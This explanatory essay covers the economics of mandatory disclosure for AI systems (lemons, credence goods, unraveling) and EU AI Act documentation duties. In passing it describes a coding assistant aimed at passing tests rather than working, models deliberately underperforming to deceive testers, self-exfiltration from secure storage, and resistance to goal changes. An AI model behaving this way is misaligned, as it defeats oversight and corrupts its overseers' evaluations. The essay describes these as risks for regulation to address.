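# Mandatory disclosure rules as a remedy for information asymmetry about AI systems

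## Why buyers cannot judge AI systems and how a disclosure duty is meant to help

A mandatory disclosure rule is a law that makes a seller state certain facts about its product to buyers, to a regulator or to the public. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics, traces such rules in the United States from the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 through company accounts, loan terms, toxic releases and nutrition labels to hospital report cards. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require AI developers to document, publish or report some of what they know about their models.

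The usual reason for mandatory disclosure laws is information asymmetry, which means that one party to a sale knows something about the product that the other does not. The company that trained an AI model has tested it, watched it fail and heard from earlier customers. A hospital or bank that wants to use the model has seen a demonstration and a price list. It may also have read the system card (or model card), which the developer publishes to describe the model's uses, limits and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes the evaluations the company ran before release and the risks it inferred from them. But the developer writes the card, and the buyer has few ways to check it.

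### The lemons argument

Besides leading to bad purchases, information asymmetry can prevent trade that would have benefited both sides. Akerlof (1970) showed this in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a dud. A buyer cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

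Suppose that half of the AI systems on sale are good, worth 100 to a buyer and costing 80 to supply, and the other half are bad, worth 20 and costing 10. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value, 60. At that price, sellers of bad systems make 50 on each sale, but sellers of good systems would lose 20, so they leave the market. Buyers realize that the systems still on sale must be bad, and the price falls to 20.

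| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer | 100 | 20 |
| Cost to supply | 80 | 10 |
| Gain from a sale | 20 | 10 |
| Outcome when buyers cannot tell | No sale | Sells for 20 at most |
| Outcome with a truthful label | Sells for 80 to 100 | Sells for 10 to 20 |

For every hundred systems, the market loses 50 sales that would each have produced a gain of 20, a total loss of 1,000 out of a possible 1,500. This can happen without anyone being cheated, since the buyers of bad systems end up paying a fair price for them. The loss falls on the firms that could have supplied better systems and the customers who would have paid for them.

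Whether good sellers leave the market depends on the share of systems that are good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, states the general condition that good sellers leave when a good unit is worth more to them than the average unit is worth to buyers. In the example, the average value to buyers is 20 + 80*q*, where *q* is the share of good systems. Once three quarters of the systems are good, the average reaches 80, which is what a good system is worth to its seller, and the good sellers can stay.

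With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's own model, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. At a price of 1.50, buyers value the cars on offer at about 1.13 on average. If the price falls to 1.13, that average falls to about 0.84, and so on until no cars are sold.

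Truthful labels solve this problem. If every system in the example is correctly labeled "good" or "bad", good systems can sell for between 80 and 100 and bad ones for between 10 and 20. This difference in prices recovers the missing 1,000 without improving any system. Sellers of good systems have a reason to publish such labels even if no law requires it, and this can push other sellers to follow, a process called unraveling. The case for a legal duty therefore depends on when unraveling fails.

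Akerlof's lemons argument has to be applied to each quality of an AI system separately. *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), an economics blog post, uses the argument to predict that the market for high-quality language models will fail. That prediction has not held up for quality in general. Customers can evidently judge some differences between models, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, presents a flagship model next to two cheaper ones, a line-up that would make little sense if they could not tell a better model from a worse one. The post's closing suggestion, which concerns safety, is harder to dismiss. If users cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one even after using it, they will not pay extra for safety, and developers that spend money on it will be at a disadvantage.

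### Which qualities a buyer can judge

Economists sort products by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Nelson (1970), in *Information and consumer behavior*, distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Clothes are a standard example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. In car repair, the classic case, the car runs again but the driver does not know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.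 One would expect this difference if patients who can judge a diagnosis get fewer unnecessary operations, though doctors may simply be healthier.

An AI system has qualities of all three types. Speed is a search quality because a short trial reveals it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) puts price and interface in the same group. It contrasts them with reliability and the risk of hallucination (fluent but invented output), which users often cannot observe well even after use.

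Whether buyers can judge an AI system's accuracy depends on what they use it for. A programmer who asks for a short script can run it and see whether it works, so accuracy is an experience quality. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never learn whether the answer was right, so accuracy is a credence quality. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,263 participants did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm. The participants could not verify how good the algorithm was. Explaining how it worked helped them notice its bias but made their decisions worse, while telling them the correct answer after every round made their decisions better. This was one online experiment with one kind of task, but it suggests that requiring technical documentation may not improve buyers' decisions, because such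 documentation is mostly explanation rather than feedback.

Most buyers cannot test an AI system enough times to detect rare failures. Suppose a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 uses. A buyer who tries it on 100 tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. After 1,000 tasks, the chance is still 90 percent. A developer with records of millions of uses could know the failure rate quite precisely.

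Buyers may also be unable to tell what a model's goals are, meaning what its behavior is directed at. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals in as rules, so the goals may differ from those they intended. This mismatch is called misalignment. For example, one coding assistant might be directed at writing programs that work, and another at passing whatever tests the programs will face. As long as the tests are good, both produce the same code, so a customer could use either for years without learning which one it had bought.

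Akerlof listed several market remedies for hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Most of them weaken when buyers cannot judge the product even after buying it. Customers can punish a brand for a bad product only if they notice that it was bad. Dranove and Jin point out that warranties tend to cover narrow matters such as complete failure, and are uncommon for professional services because clients have trouble judging even finished work. Buyers cannot assess a credence quality during a free trial, so the seller of a poor system can offer one too. Some AI sellers do give a kind of guarantee. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses without a cap, to keep up sales. An indemnity helps when a loss is visible and the customer can trace it to the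 system. In other cases, the obvious remedy is to require the party that already has the information to disclose it.

### What the seller knows

That move assumes that the seller does have the information. For AI systems this is true of some facts and false of others.

The developer knows some facts about its system, such as the scores on tests it has run and the failures it has seen. It could pay to find out others. For example, if nobody has measured how often a model gives wrong medical advice in Swahili, neither the developer nor its customers know the answer, but the developer could fund a study. Nobody can yet find out a third group of facts, because no reliable method exists. At present, this group largely includes a model's goals. Only the facts that the developer already knows are cases of information asymmetry in Akerlof's sense.

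Ignorance has different effects when buyers and sellers share it. Akerlof also considered a market in which both sides hold the same estimates of each car's quality, and found that trade continues at a price that reflects the quality they expect. The same is true in the AI example if neither side can tell which systems are good and sellers learn their costs only after the sale. Each seller then expects a cost of 45 and each buyer expects a value of 60, so every system can sell at a price in between. This symmetric ignorance drives no good sellers out of the market, but half the buyers still end up with a system worth 20, and a label cannot warn them because nobody knows which systems are bad.

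A duty to disclose achieves little on its own when a developer would have to pay for a test to learn a fact, because a company that has not run the test has no result to report. The law has to require the test as well. This can be expensive, and Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that collecting and disclosing information can take substantial resources. They also advise governments to look for other tools, such as safety standards and outright bans, where a risk cannot be clearly communicated or no agreed measure exists. Facts that nobody can yet find out have no agreed measure, almost by definition.

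Developers' own documents show that they, too, have limited knowledge of their systems. In a note of September 9, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, also in 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing its increased uncertainty following disclosures about recent incidents. Anthropic was still unsure about this risk, although it surely knew more about the model than any customer did.

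There is arguably an asymmetry even here, since a developer knows how thin its evidence is and a buyer may not. Disclosing this is useful, but unlike the label in the example, it does not separate good systems from bad.

### From a known fact to a better product

Even when the developer knows a fact, publishing it is only an early step. Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which consumers must see the new information, understand it and use it in their choices, and companies must then notice the changed choices and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal. Many policies fail at one of these steps. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) examined 15 American disclosure systems in *From Food to Finance* and judged some highly effective, some moderately effective and others ineffective.

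For AI, a disclosure duty depends on six things:

1. The seller has the fact.
2. The law demands it.
3. The statement is true.
4. Someone reads and understands it.
5. That reader has an alternative.
6. Sellers improve their products in response.

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County, a simple example from Fung and colleagues, meet these conditions unusually well. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the front window. An inspector determines the grade using a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings and unsafe food storage. Because the inspector collects the facts, the owner can't distort them or avoid learning them. Anyone can understand a letter grade, diners can usually find another restaurant nearby, and an owner with a C has a list of what to fix.

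AI developers, by contrast, run many of the tests themselves and write up the results in documents much longer than a letter grade in a window. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong. Even the commentary is written for readers who have some familiarity with such documents.

Zhang and colleagues model a market in which only some users can interpret a truthful certificate of reliability. Two firms compete, and the more reliable system is also slower. Its average perceived advantage is the value of the added reliability multiplied by the share of users who understand the certificate, minus the value lost to the delay. If the added reliability is worth 30 to a user and the delay takes away 10, the reliable system is better by 20. But if only a quarter of users understand the certificate,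 the perceived advantage is 7.5 minus 10, so on average the better system looks slightly worse than its rival. Under some conditions, both firms then choose low quality, even though users and firms together would be better off if one firm offered the reliable system.

Intermediaries such as testers, journalists, insurers and procurement offices can read disclosures in place of buyers and turn them into advice or pressure. Tomei and colleagues base much of their case for standardized AI disclosures on such intermediaries, including insurers, auditors and investors. An insurer, for example, can employ someone to read 200 pages of disclosures and use them to set a premium, which the customer understands at once. However, Weil and colleagues warn that intermediaries' interests may not match those of the people they claim to represent.

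Readers need to be able to act on a warning as well as understand it. The warning may change nothing if every available model has the same defect, or if a firm has built its product around one supplier's model and cannot easily switch. A regulator needs the legal power to act on what it reads, whether or not a rival product exists.

The last step, improvement by sellers, sometimes comes early. Weil and colleagues report that when American law required chemical companies to disclose their toxic pollution, some began cutting it before the public or the press had responded. A duty to publish can therefore change how a company behaves even if few people read its report, but only if the company has something to measure.

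## When sellers reveal quality without being forced to

Unraveling begins when sellers of good systems prove their quality in order to charge more. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions disclosure then spreads from the best sellers to nearly all the others. Where that happens, a legal duty to disclose adds little.

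### From the best seller down

Suppose AI systems come in five equally common quality levels, worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to a buyer. Each seller knows its system's quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know how common each level is but can't tell which one a silent seller has, so they offer every silent seller the average value of the undisclosed systems. If nobody discloses, that average is 60, and a seller whose system is worth 100 can gain 40 by proving it. Once the sellers of the best systems disclose, the average for the rest falls to 50, so sellers whose systems are worth 80 have a reason to disclose too.

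| Qualities still silent | Price of a silent system | Gain to the best silent seller from disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

Sellers can disclose simultaneously rather than in rounds. A buyer who follows the reasoning to its end will assume that any silent seller has the worst quality, so every seller above that level does better by disclosing. Only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers correctly infer their quality from their silence. As Dranove and Jin point out, a costly government mandate would then be inefficient and unnecessary.

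They also list eight assumptions behind this result, several of them strong. How much a mandate helps in a given market depends on which assumption fails there, since it does little about some of these failures.

### Costs, rivals and proof

Suppose that proving a system's quality costs the seller 25, for example in fees to an outside tester. The best sellers still disclose, because they keep 75 after that cost and would get only 60 by staying silent. Sellers of systems worth 80 then disclose too, because they keep 55 and would now get only 50 by staying silent. But sellers of systems worth 60 stay silent, because disclosing would leave them with 35 instead of 40. The three lowest qualities therefore all sell at 40.

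Jovanovic (1982) showed that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a quality threshold disclose. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) reached a similar result for company managers, whose disclosures may be costly because they help competitors. An AI developer could face such a cost if a detailed test report showed rivals how it had trained a model, or attackers how to get around its safeguards.

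The case for a mandate is weak when cost is the only reason sellers stay silent. Jovanovic found that forcing everyone to disclose then produces more disclosure than is best for society. In the example, with one seller of each quality, a mandate would make the three silent sellers spend a total of 75. The price of the 60 system would rise by 20 and the price of the 20 system would fall by 20, so buyers as a group would pay the same as before. The money would be better spent if the information also helped buyers choose systems that suited them or led sellers to improve.

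Sellers sometimes stay silent for other reasons. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American health maintenance organizations (HMOs), a type of health insurer. Only half voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national committee. Cost was not the main explanation, since some HMOs reported their data to the committee but told it not to publish their results by name. The decision seemed to depend more on how an HMO wanted to set itself apart from competitors. In theory, two rival firms may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because customers who can compare quality may also push prices down. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful, because the subject could put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer might hesitate to advertise a low rate of dangerous failures for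 the same reason.

Unraveling also requires sellers to prove their claims. If they could all claim a quality of 100 without being caught, they would, and buyers would go back to offering 60. A certificate helps only if the certifier checks the claim. One study in Dranove and Jin's review found that websites certified as trustworthy by TRUSTe, an organization that did little verification, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

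### Sellers who may have nothing to report

In the basic argument, buyers are sure that the seller knows its own quality. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined what happens when buyers are unsure. A silent seller may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result, and a seller with no result cannot prove that it has none.

In a hypothetical market of 100 sellers, there are 20 at each quality level (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), and half of each group have tested their systems and can prove the result. The 50 untested systems are worth 60 on average. Tested sellers whose systems are worth 60 or more all disclose. That leaves 70 sellers silent, made up of the 50 untested sellers, ten tested sellers of 20 and ten tested sellers of 40. Their systems are worth 3,600 in total, or about 51 each. A tested seller of 40 would lose about 11 by disclosing, so unraveling stops,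 and the tested sellers of 20 and 40 stay hidden among those who have no evidence.

Buyers in this example pay about 51 for a system with no disclosed results, which is what such systems are worth on average. Sellers who haven't tested their systems lose money, because those systems are worth 60 on average, and the difference goes to sellers who are hiding bad results.

Buyers grow more suspicious of silence as testing becomes more common. If fewer than one seller in six lacks test results, sellers whose tests show a system worth 40 also disclose. If only one in ten lacks them, a system sold without disclosure fetches about 34. Sellers with test results for the worst systems still hide theirs as long as a seller can plausibly claim to have none.

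If a law ordered sellers to publish whatever results they had, an official, like a buyer, could not tell from a company's silence whether a result exists. To enforce the law, the official would need access to the company's records, or the law would have to require the test itself. Requiring tests changes what companies choose to investigate.

### Buyers who do not assume the worst

So far, buyers have drawn the right conclusion from silence. If they instead treat a silent system as average and offer 60 for it, no matter who has already disclosed, the sellers of systems worth 20 and 40 have no reason to disclose, and buyers pay 60 for systems worth 30 on average. A mandate helps buyers most directly with this failure, because it corrects a mistake that keeps making them overpay.

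Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people are skeptical enough when information is withheld from them. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their decisions. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was, on the whole, a sensible response to the receivers' lack of skepticism.

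Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured the gap in an experiment with 414 students in New York. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each graded A to D. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender could show balls to the receiver but could not fake them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

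Unraveling was substantial but incomplete. When senders had a single ball and could show it, they did so 66 percent of the time. Theory predicted at least 78 percent, with senders hiding nothing except perhaps a D. When they had three balls and could show all of them, they showed 63 percent of the balls, against a predicted minimum of 73 percent. These figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, when participants had seen the truth after every earlier round. Even then, receivers' guesses were too high on average.

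Salad dressing offers a similar case from a real market. Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition facts on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, all the low-fat dressings had a nutrition label, but most of the higher-fat ones did not. Dranove and Jin report that fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and that the fattiest lost significant sales once the law required labels.

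Shoppers would not have abandoned the fattiest dressings after the new labels appeared if they had already assumed that every unlabeled dressing was that fatty, so the law gave them new information. Why unraveling had stopped is less clear. Labels cost little and manufacturers can easily measure the fat in their dressings, so neither Jovanovic's explanation nor Dye's fits very well. Inattentive shoppers seem a more likely explanation, though some people may prefer a fattier dressing, in which case fat content does not rank products from best to worst.

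### Choosing among many results

The basic argument also assumes that quality has a single dimension, which a seller either discloses or does not. A seller with several qualities can disclose some and omit others. In an experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compared senders who had one attribute to disclose with senders who had two. Those with two disclosed more unfavorable information, because they expected that revealing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers did not in fact become more suspicious, so the improvement in disclosure depended on a mistaken belief that a regulator would not want to rely on.

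A seller may have many pieces of evidence about even a single quality but room to show only a few. Farina and colleagues tested this by giving some senders 10 or 50 balls but letting them show only one or three. Outright concealment almost disappeared. Senders who could show one ball always did, and those who could show three used at least 95 percent of their slots. They mostly picked their best balls. With an A counted as 4 and a D as 1, the average grade for senders who could show one ball rose from 2.31 when they had one to 3.63 when they had ten.

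A truthful result can become almost worthless in this way. Only one in ten balls in the yellow urn is an A, but a sender who draws 50 balls from it has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one, so the receiver learns almost nothing from being shown an A. Farina and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess. When the sender shows one ball, this correlation is in theory 0.48 if the sender has only that ball and 0.05 if the sender has 50.

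Selection is less harmful when the sender has to show more. A sender with ten draws has about a 90 percent chance of holding at least three As if the urn is red, but only a 7 percent chance if it is yellow. Three As out of ten are therefore strong evidence for the red urn, and the predicted correlation is 0.85, compared with 0.70 for a sender who has only three balls and shows them all. With 50 draws, even the yellow urn produces at least three As about 89 percent of the time, and the predicted correlation drops to 0.24.

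The receivers partly accounted for this selection, and were more skeptical of the same message when the sender had more balls to choose from. But the receivers knew how many balls the sender had, and Farina and colleagues note that in many real settings only the sender knows this. They also conclude that requiring senders to fill every slot would be largely ineffective when evidence is plentiful, because senders already do so. Banning selection directly would be hard to enforce, and even where selection is impossible, their simulations of a rule requiring senders to fill every slot gave mixed results. A minority of senders were reluctant to mislead and tended to withhold good-looking evidence when the urn was yellow, so receivers could learn something from missing evidence that they could not learn under a mandate.

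### What a duty would add for AI systems

Unraveling plausibly works for the qualities of an AI system that a customer can check in a short trial, such as speed. Sellers' claims about these qualities are easy to verify, and customers can measure them if the seller publishes no figures, so a duty to disclose them would add little.

Voluntary disclosure is less likely to work for rare failures and safety. If a developer publishes nothing about how often its model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, a hospital cannot tell whether the result was bad or nobody ran the test, as in Dye's model. A disclosure duty would help if it named the tests in advance and required developers to report each result or state that they had not run the test. In the example above, a perfectly enforced rule of this kind would expose the sellers whose systems tested at 20 and 40, and the price of honestly untested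 systems would rise from 51 to 60. Buyers would still not know which of the untested systems were bad.

Buyers of AI systems may also be too trusting when a developer stays silent about quality. Large companies with procurement staff are probably more skeptical than the participants in these experiments, but they may have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback. Buyers of a credence good are in much the same position, since a buyer who never learns whether a model's advice was right won't learn what its developer's silence meant.

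Selection is probably the hardest of these problems to solve by law. A developer can run many tests under different settings and then choose which results to publish, and readers may never find out how many it ran. If a rule required only "test results", developers would submit their best ones. Specifying the tests and settings in the rule removes some of that choice. Requiring more results also helps in theory, as the urns show, but makes the report longer and harder to read. In a separate experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them decide how complicated to make the report. The senders chose a complex report more than half the time. Most of this complexity benefited the senders, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading complex reports and overestimated their ability to read them.

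Unraveling also depends on buyers being willing to pay for the quality in question. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer errors in its own accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less useful to somebody planning a cyberattack on a third party. A developer therefore gains little from proving that its model is safer in this respect, and the bank has no reason to penalize a developer that stays silent. For harms that fall mainly on outsiders, the market would not produce disclosure even if every buyer were perfectly rational. A disclosure duty could supply the information, but a regulator or someone else who cares about those outsiders would have to act on it.

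In Dye's model, a seller's silence is informative only because some sellers have evidence. As the share of sellers without evidence approaches 100 percent, the price of a silent system approaches the average of 60, and a duty to disclose would reveal less and less. If no developer can yet establish its model's goals, buyers have no reason to treat silence about those goals as bad news.

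## What the EU AI Act makes providers document, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers to disclose different information to regulators, other firms and the public. Regulators can obtain the most detail but must keep it confidential. Firms that use an AI product or build on it get less, and the public learns little about how well the product works.

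The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most documentation duties on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many tasks and go into many products. Providers of general-purpose models already have to comply, but the rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

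### Files for regulators

A provider will have to write a technical file before selling a high-risk system. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to show national authorities and notified bodies (organizations that governments have approved to assess products) that the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the file's contents, which include the system's design and data, its expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and signed and dated test reports.

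In many cases, nobody outside the company will read this file. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve a notified body. Other providers assess their own systems and keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

Providers of general-purpose models keep a similar file. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the evaluation results. Annex XI adds details such as the model's size, training data, computing power and energy use. The provider has to hand over the file only at the request of national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

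The *Model Documentation Form* is a template for this information. It is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers topics such as licensing, technical specifications, uses, datasets, computing power and energy. Each item is marked as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, which are firms that build another firm's model into their own AI systems. Downstream providers should get their items without having to ask, but the authorities must request theirs and state the legal basis and purpose. An official who has not heard of a problem may therefore have little reason to request the information about it.

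### What customers and the public get

Article 53 entitles downstream providers to information that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII sets the minimum, which is mostly practical: intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input and output formats, license terms, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not list test results or error rates. The broader requirement to explain limitations arguably obliges model providers to disclose a serious known weakness, but the law also protects their trade secrets.

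Under the Code's Transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, downstream providers can ask for further information they need. Companies that have signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days. Downstream providers can also report a suspected breach of the rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

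Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the model's technical documentation or inform downstream providers, unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can download and examine an open model, but the download does not include the developer's test results.

The Act calls an organization that uses an AI system in its own work a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems will receive instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. When appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for specific groups. Of all the Act's documents, these instructions are the closest to the truthful label in the lemons example. But a company that buys a chatbot to draft marketing emails has no right to them, because that use is not high-risk.

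The public gets a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. Under the Act, this summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it reveals little about the model's quality. Article 50 separately requires providers and deployers of certain systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark or label some AI-generated content.

The high-risk rules will require providers of systems with most of the listed uses to register them in a public EU database and include the instructions for use, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A journalist or a competitor could then read the accuracy figures in those instructions.

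### Reports on the most advanced models

Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

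The Code of Practice turns these duties into a detailed document, the Safety and Security Model Report. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. A company that has signed this part of the Code gives the AI Office its report by the time it puts the model on the market, without waiting for a request. It can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the company must immediately send its reasons for releasing the model.

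The Model Report must contain:

- a description of the model and its use, and a specification of how the company intends it to behave
- the company's reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the methods used and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
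- the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The requirements for evaluation results address the selection problem from the urn experiments by barring companies from sending only their best results or most flattering transcripts. But companies still judge which results are relevant, and five samples reliably reveal only common problems. If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of test runs, five random samples have a 41 percent chance of including at least one case, and the chance falls to about 5 percent if it misbehaves in 1 percent of runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and companies must add any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

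Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. It also lists model "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, as potential sources of risk. These include misalignment with human intent, disregard for the law and collusion with other AI systems.

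The Code requires companies to establish less about these tendencies. The Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of them. Signatories must sort risks into tiers based on what a model can do, but may leave out its tendencies. They must estimate how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, but a rating such as "moderate" can be enough if they justify it. They must also try to keep the model from deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. The AI Office therefore learns how the company wants the model to behave and why the company considers the risk acceptable, but the Code does not require the company to show what the model's goals are.

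When signatories learn that their model was involved in a serious incident, their first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying itself out of the company's secure storage.

The public may see only a summary of the Model Report. Signatories must publish one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Outside testers could reveal more. Signatories must give enough testers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the testers' findings for more than 30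 business days.

### Why regulators keep the files confidential

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies to keep the information companies give them confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The rule is meant to help authorities cooperate, keep inspections effective and protect public and national security. Officials may request only the information they strictly need.

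Confidentiality reduces the risk, described earlier, that a detailed test report can help competitors or attackers. A law that made companies publish all their documentation would probably have to require less of it.

But information that only a regulator sees cannot change what buyers are willing to pay. In the lemons example, if only a regulator can read the labels, sellers of good systems still leave the market, and the gain from trade is 500 per hundred systems. If the regulator bans the bad systems, the good ones can sell and the gain rises to 1,000. Public labels would raise it to 1,500, because buyers who wanted a cheap system could still buy one.

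### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The original timetable, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set a later start for the provision on fines. Providers of models that were already on sale when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

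The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission can also demand information or access to a model, require safety measures and order a recall. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice".

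| Duty | Main content | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file (Article 53, Annex XI) | Design, training, evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2, 2025 |
| Information for integration (Article 53, Annex XII) | Uses, limitations, technical requirements | Downstream providers | August 2, 2025 |
| Training-content summary (Article 53) | Content used to train the model | Public | August 2, 2025 |
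| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Serious incidents; Model Report for signatories of the Code | AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
| AI notices and marking (Article 50) | Whether an interaction or some content comes from AI | People who encounter it | August 2, 2026 |
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Design, tests, accuracy, risks | National authorities and notified bodies | December 2, 2027 (listed uses); August 2, 2028 (regulated products) |
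| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks | Deployers; also the public for most listed uses | Same as the technical file |

The high-risk dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also gave providers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 until December 2, 2026 to mark their output, but it did not amend Article 53 or 55.

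The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start. Providers can keep selling new units of the same type and model, and have to comply only after they significantly change the design. A company that launches a product in 2027 could sell it for years without giving customers the Article 13 instructions. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

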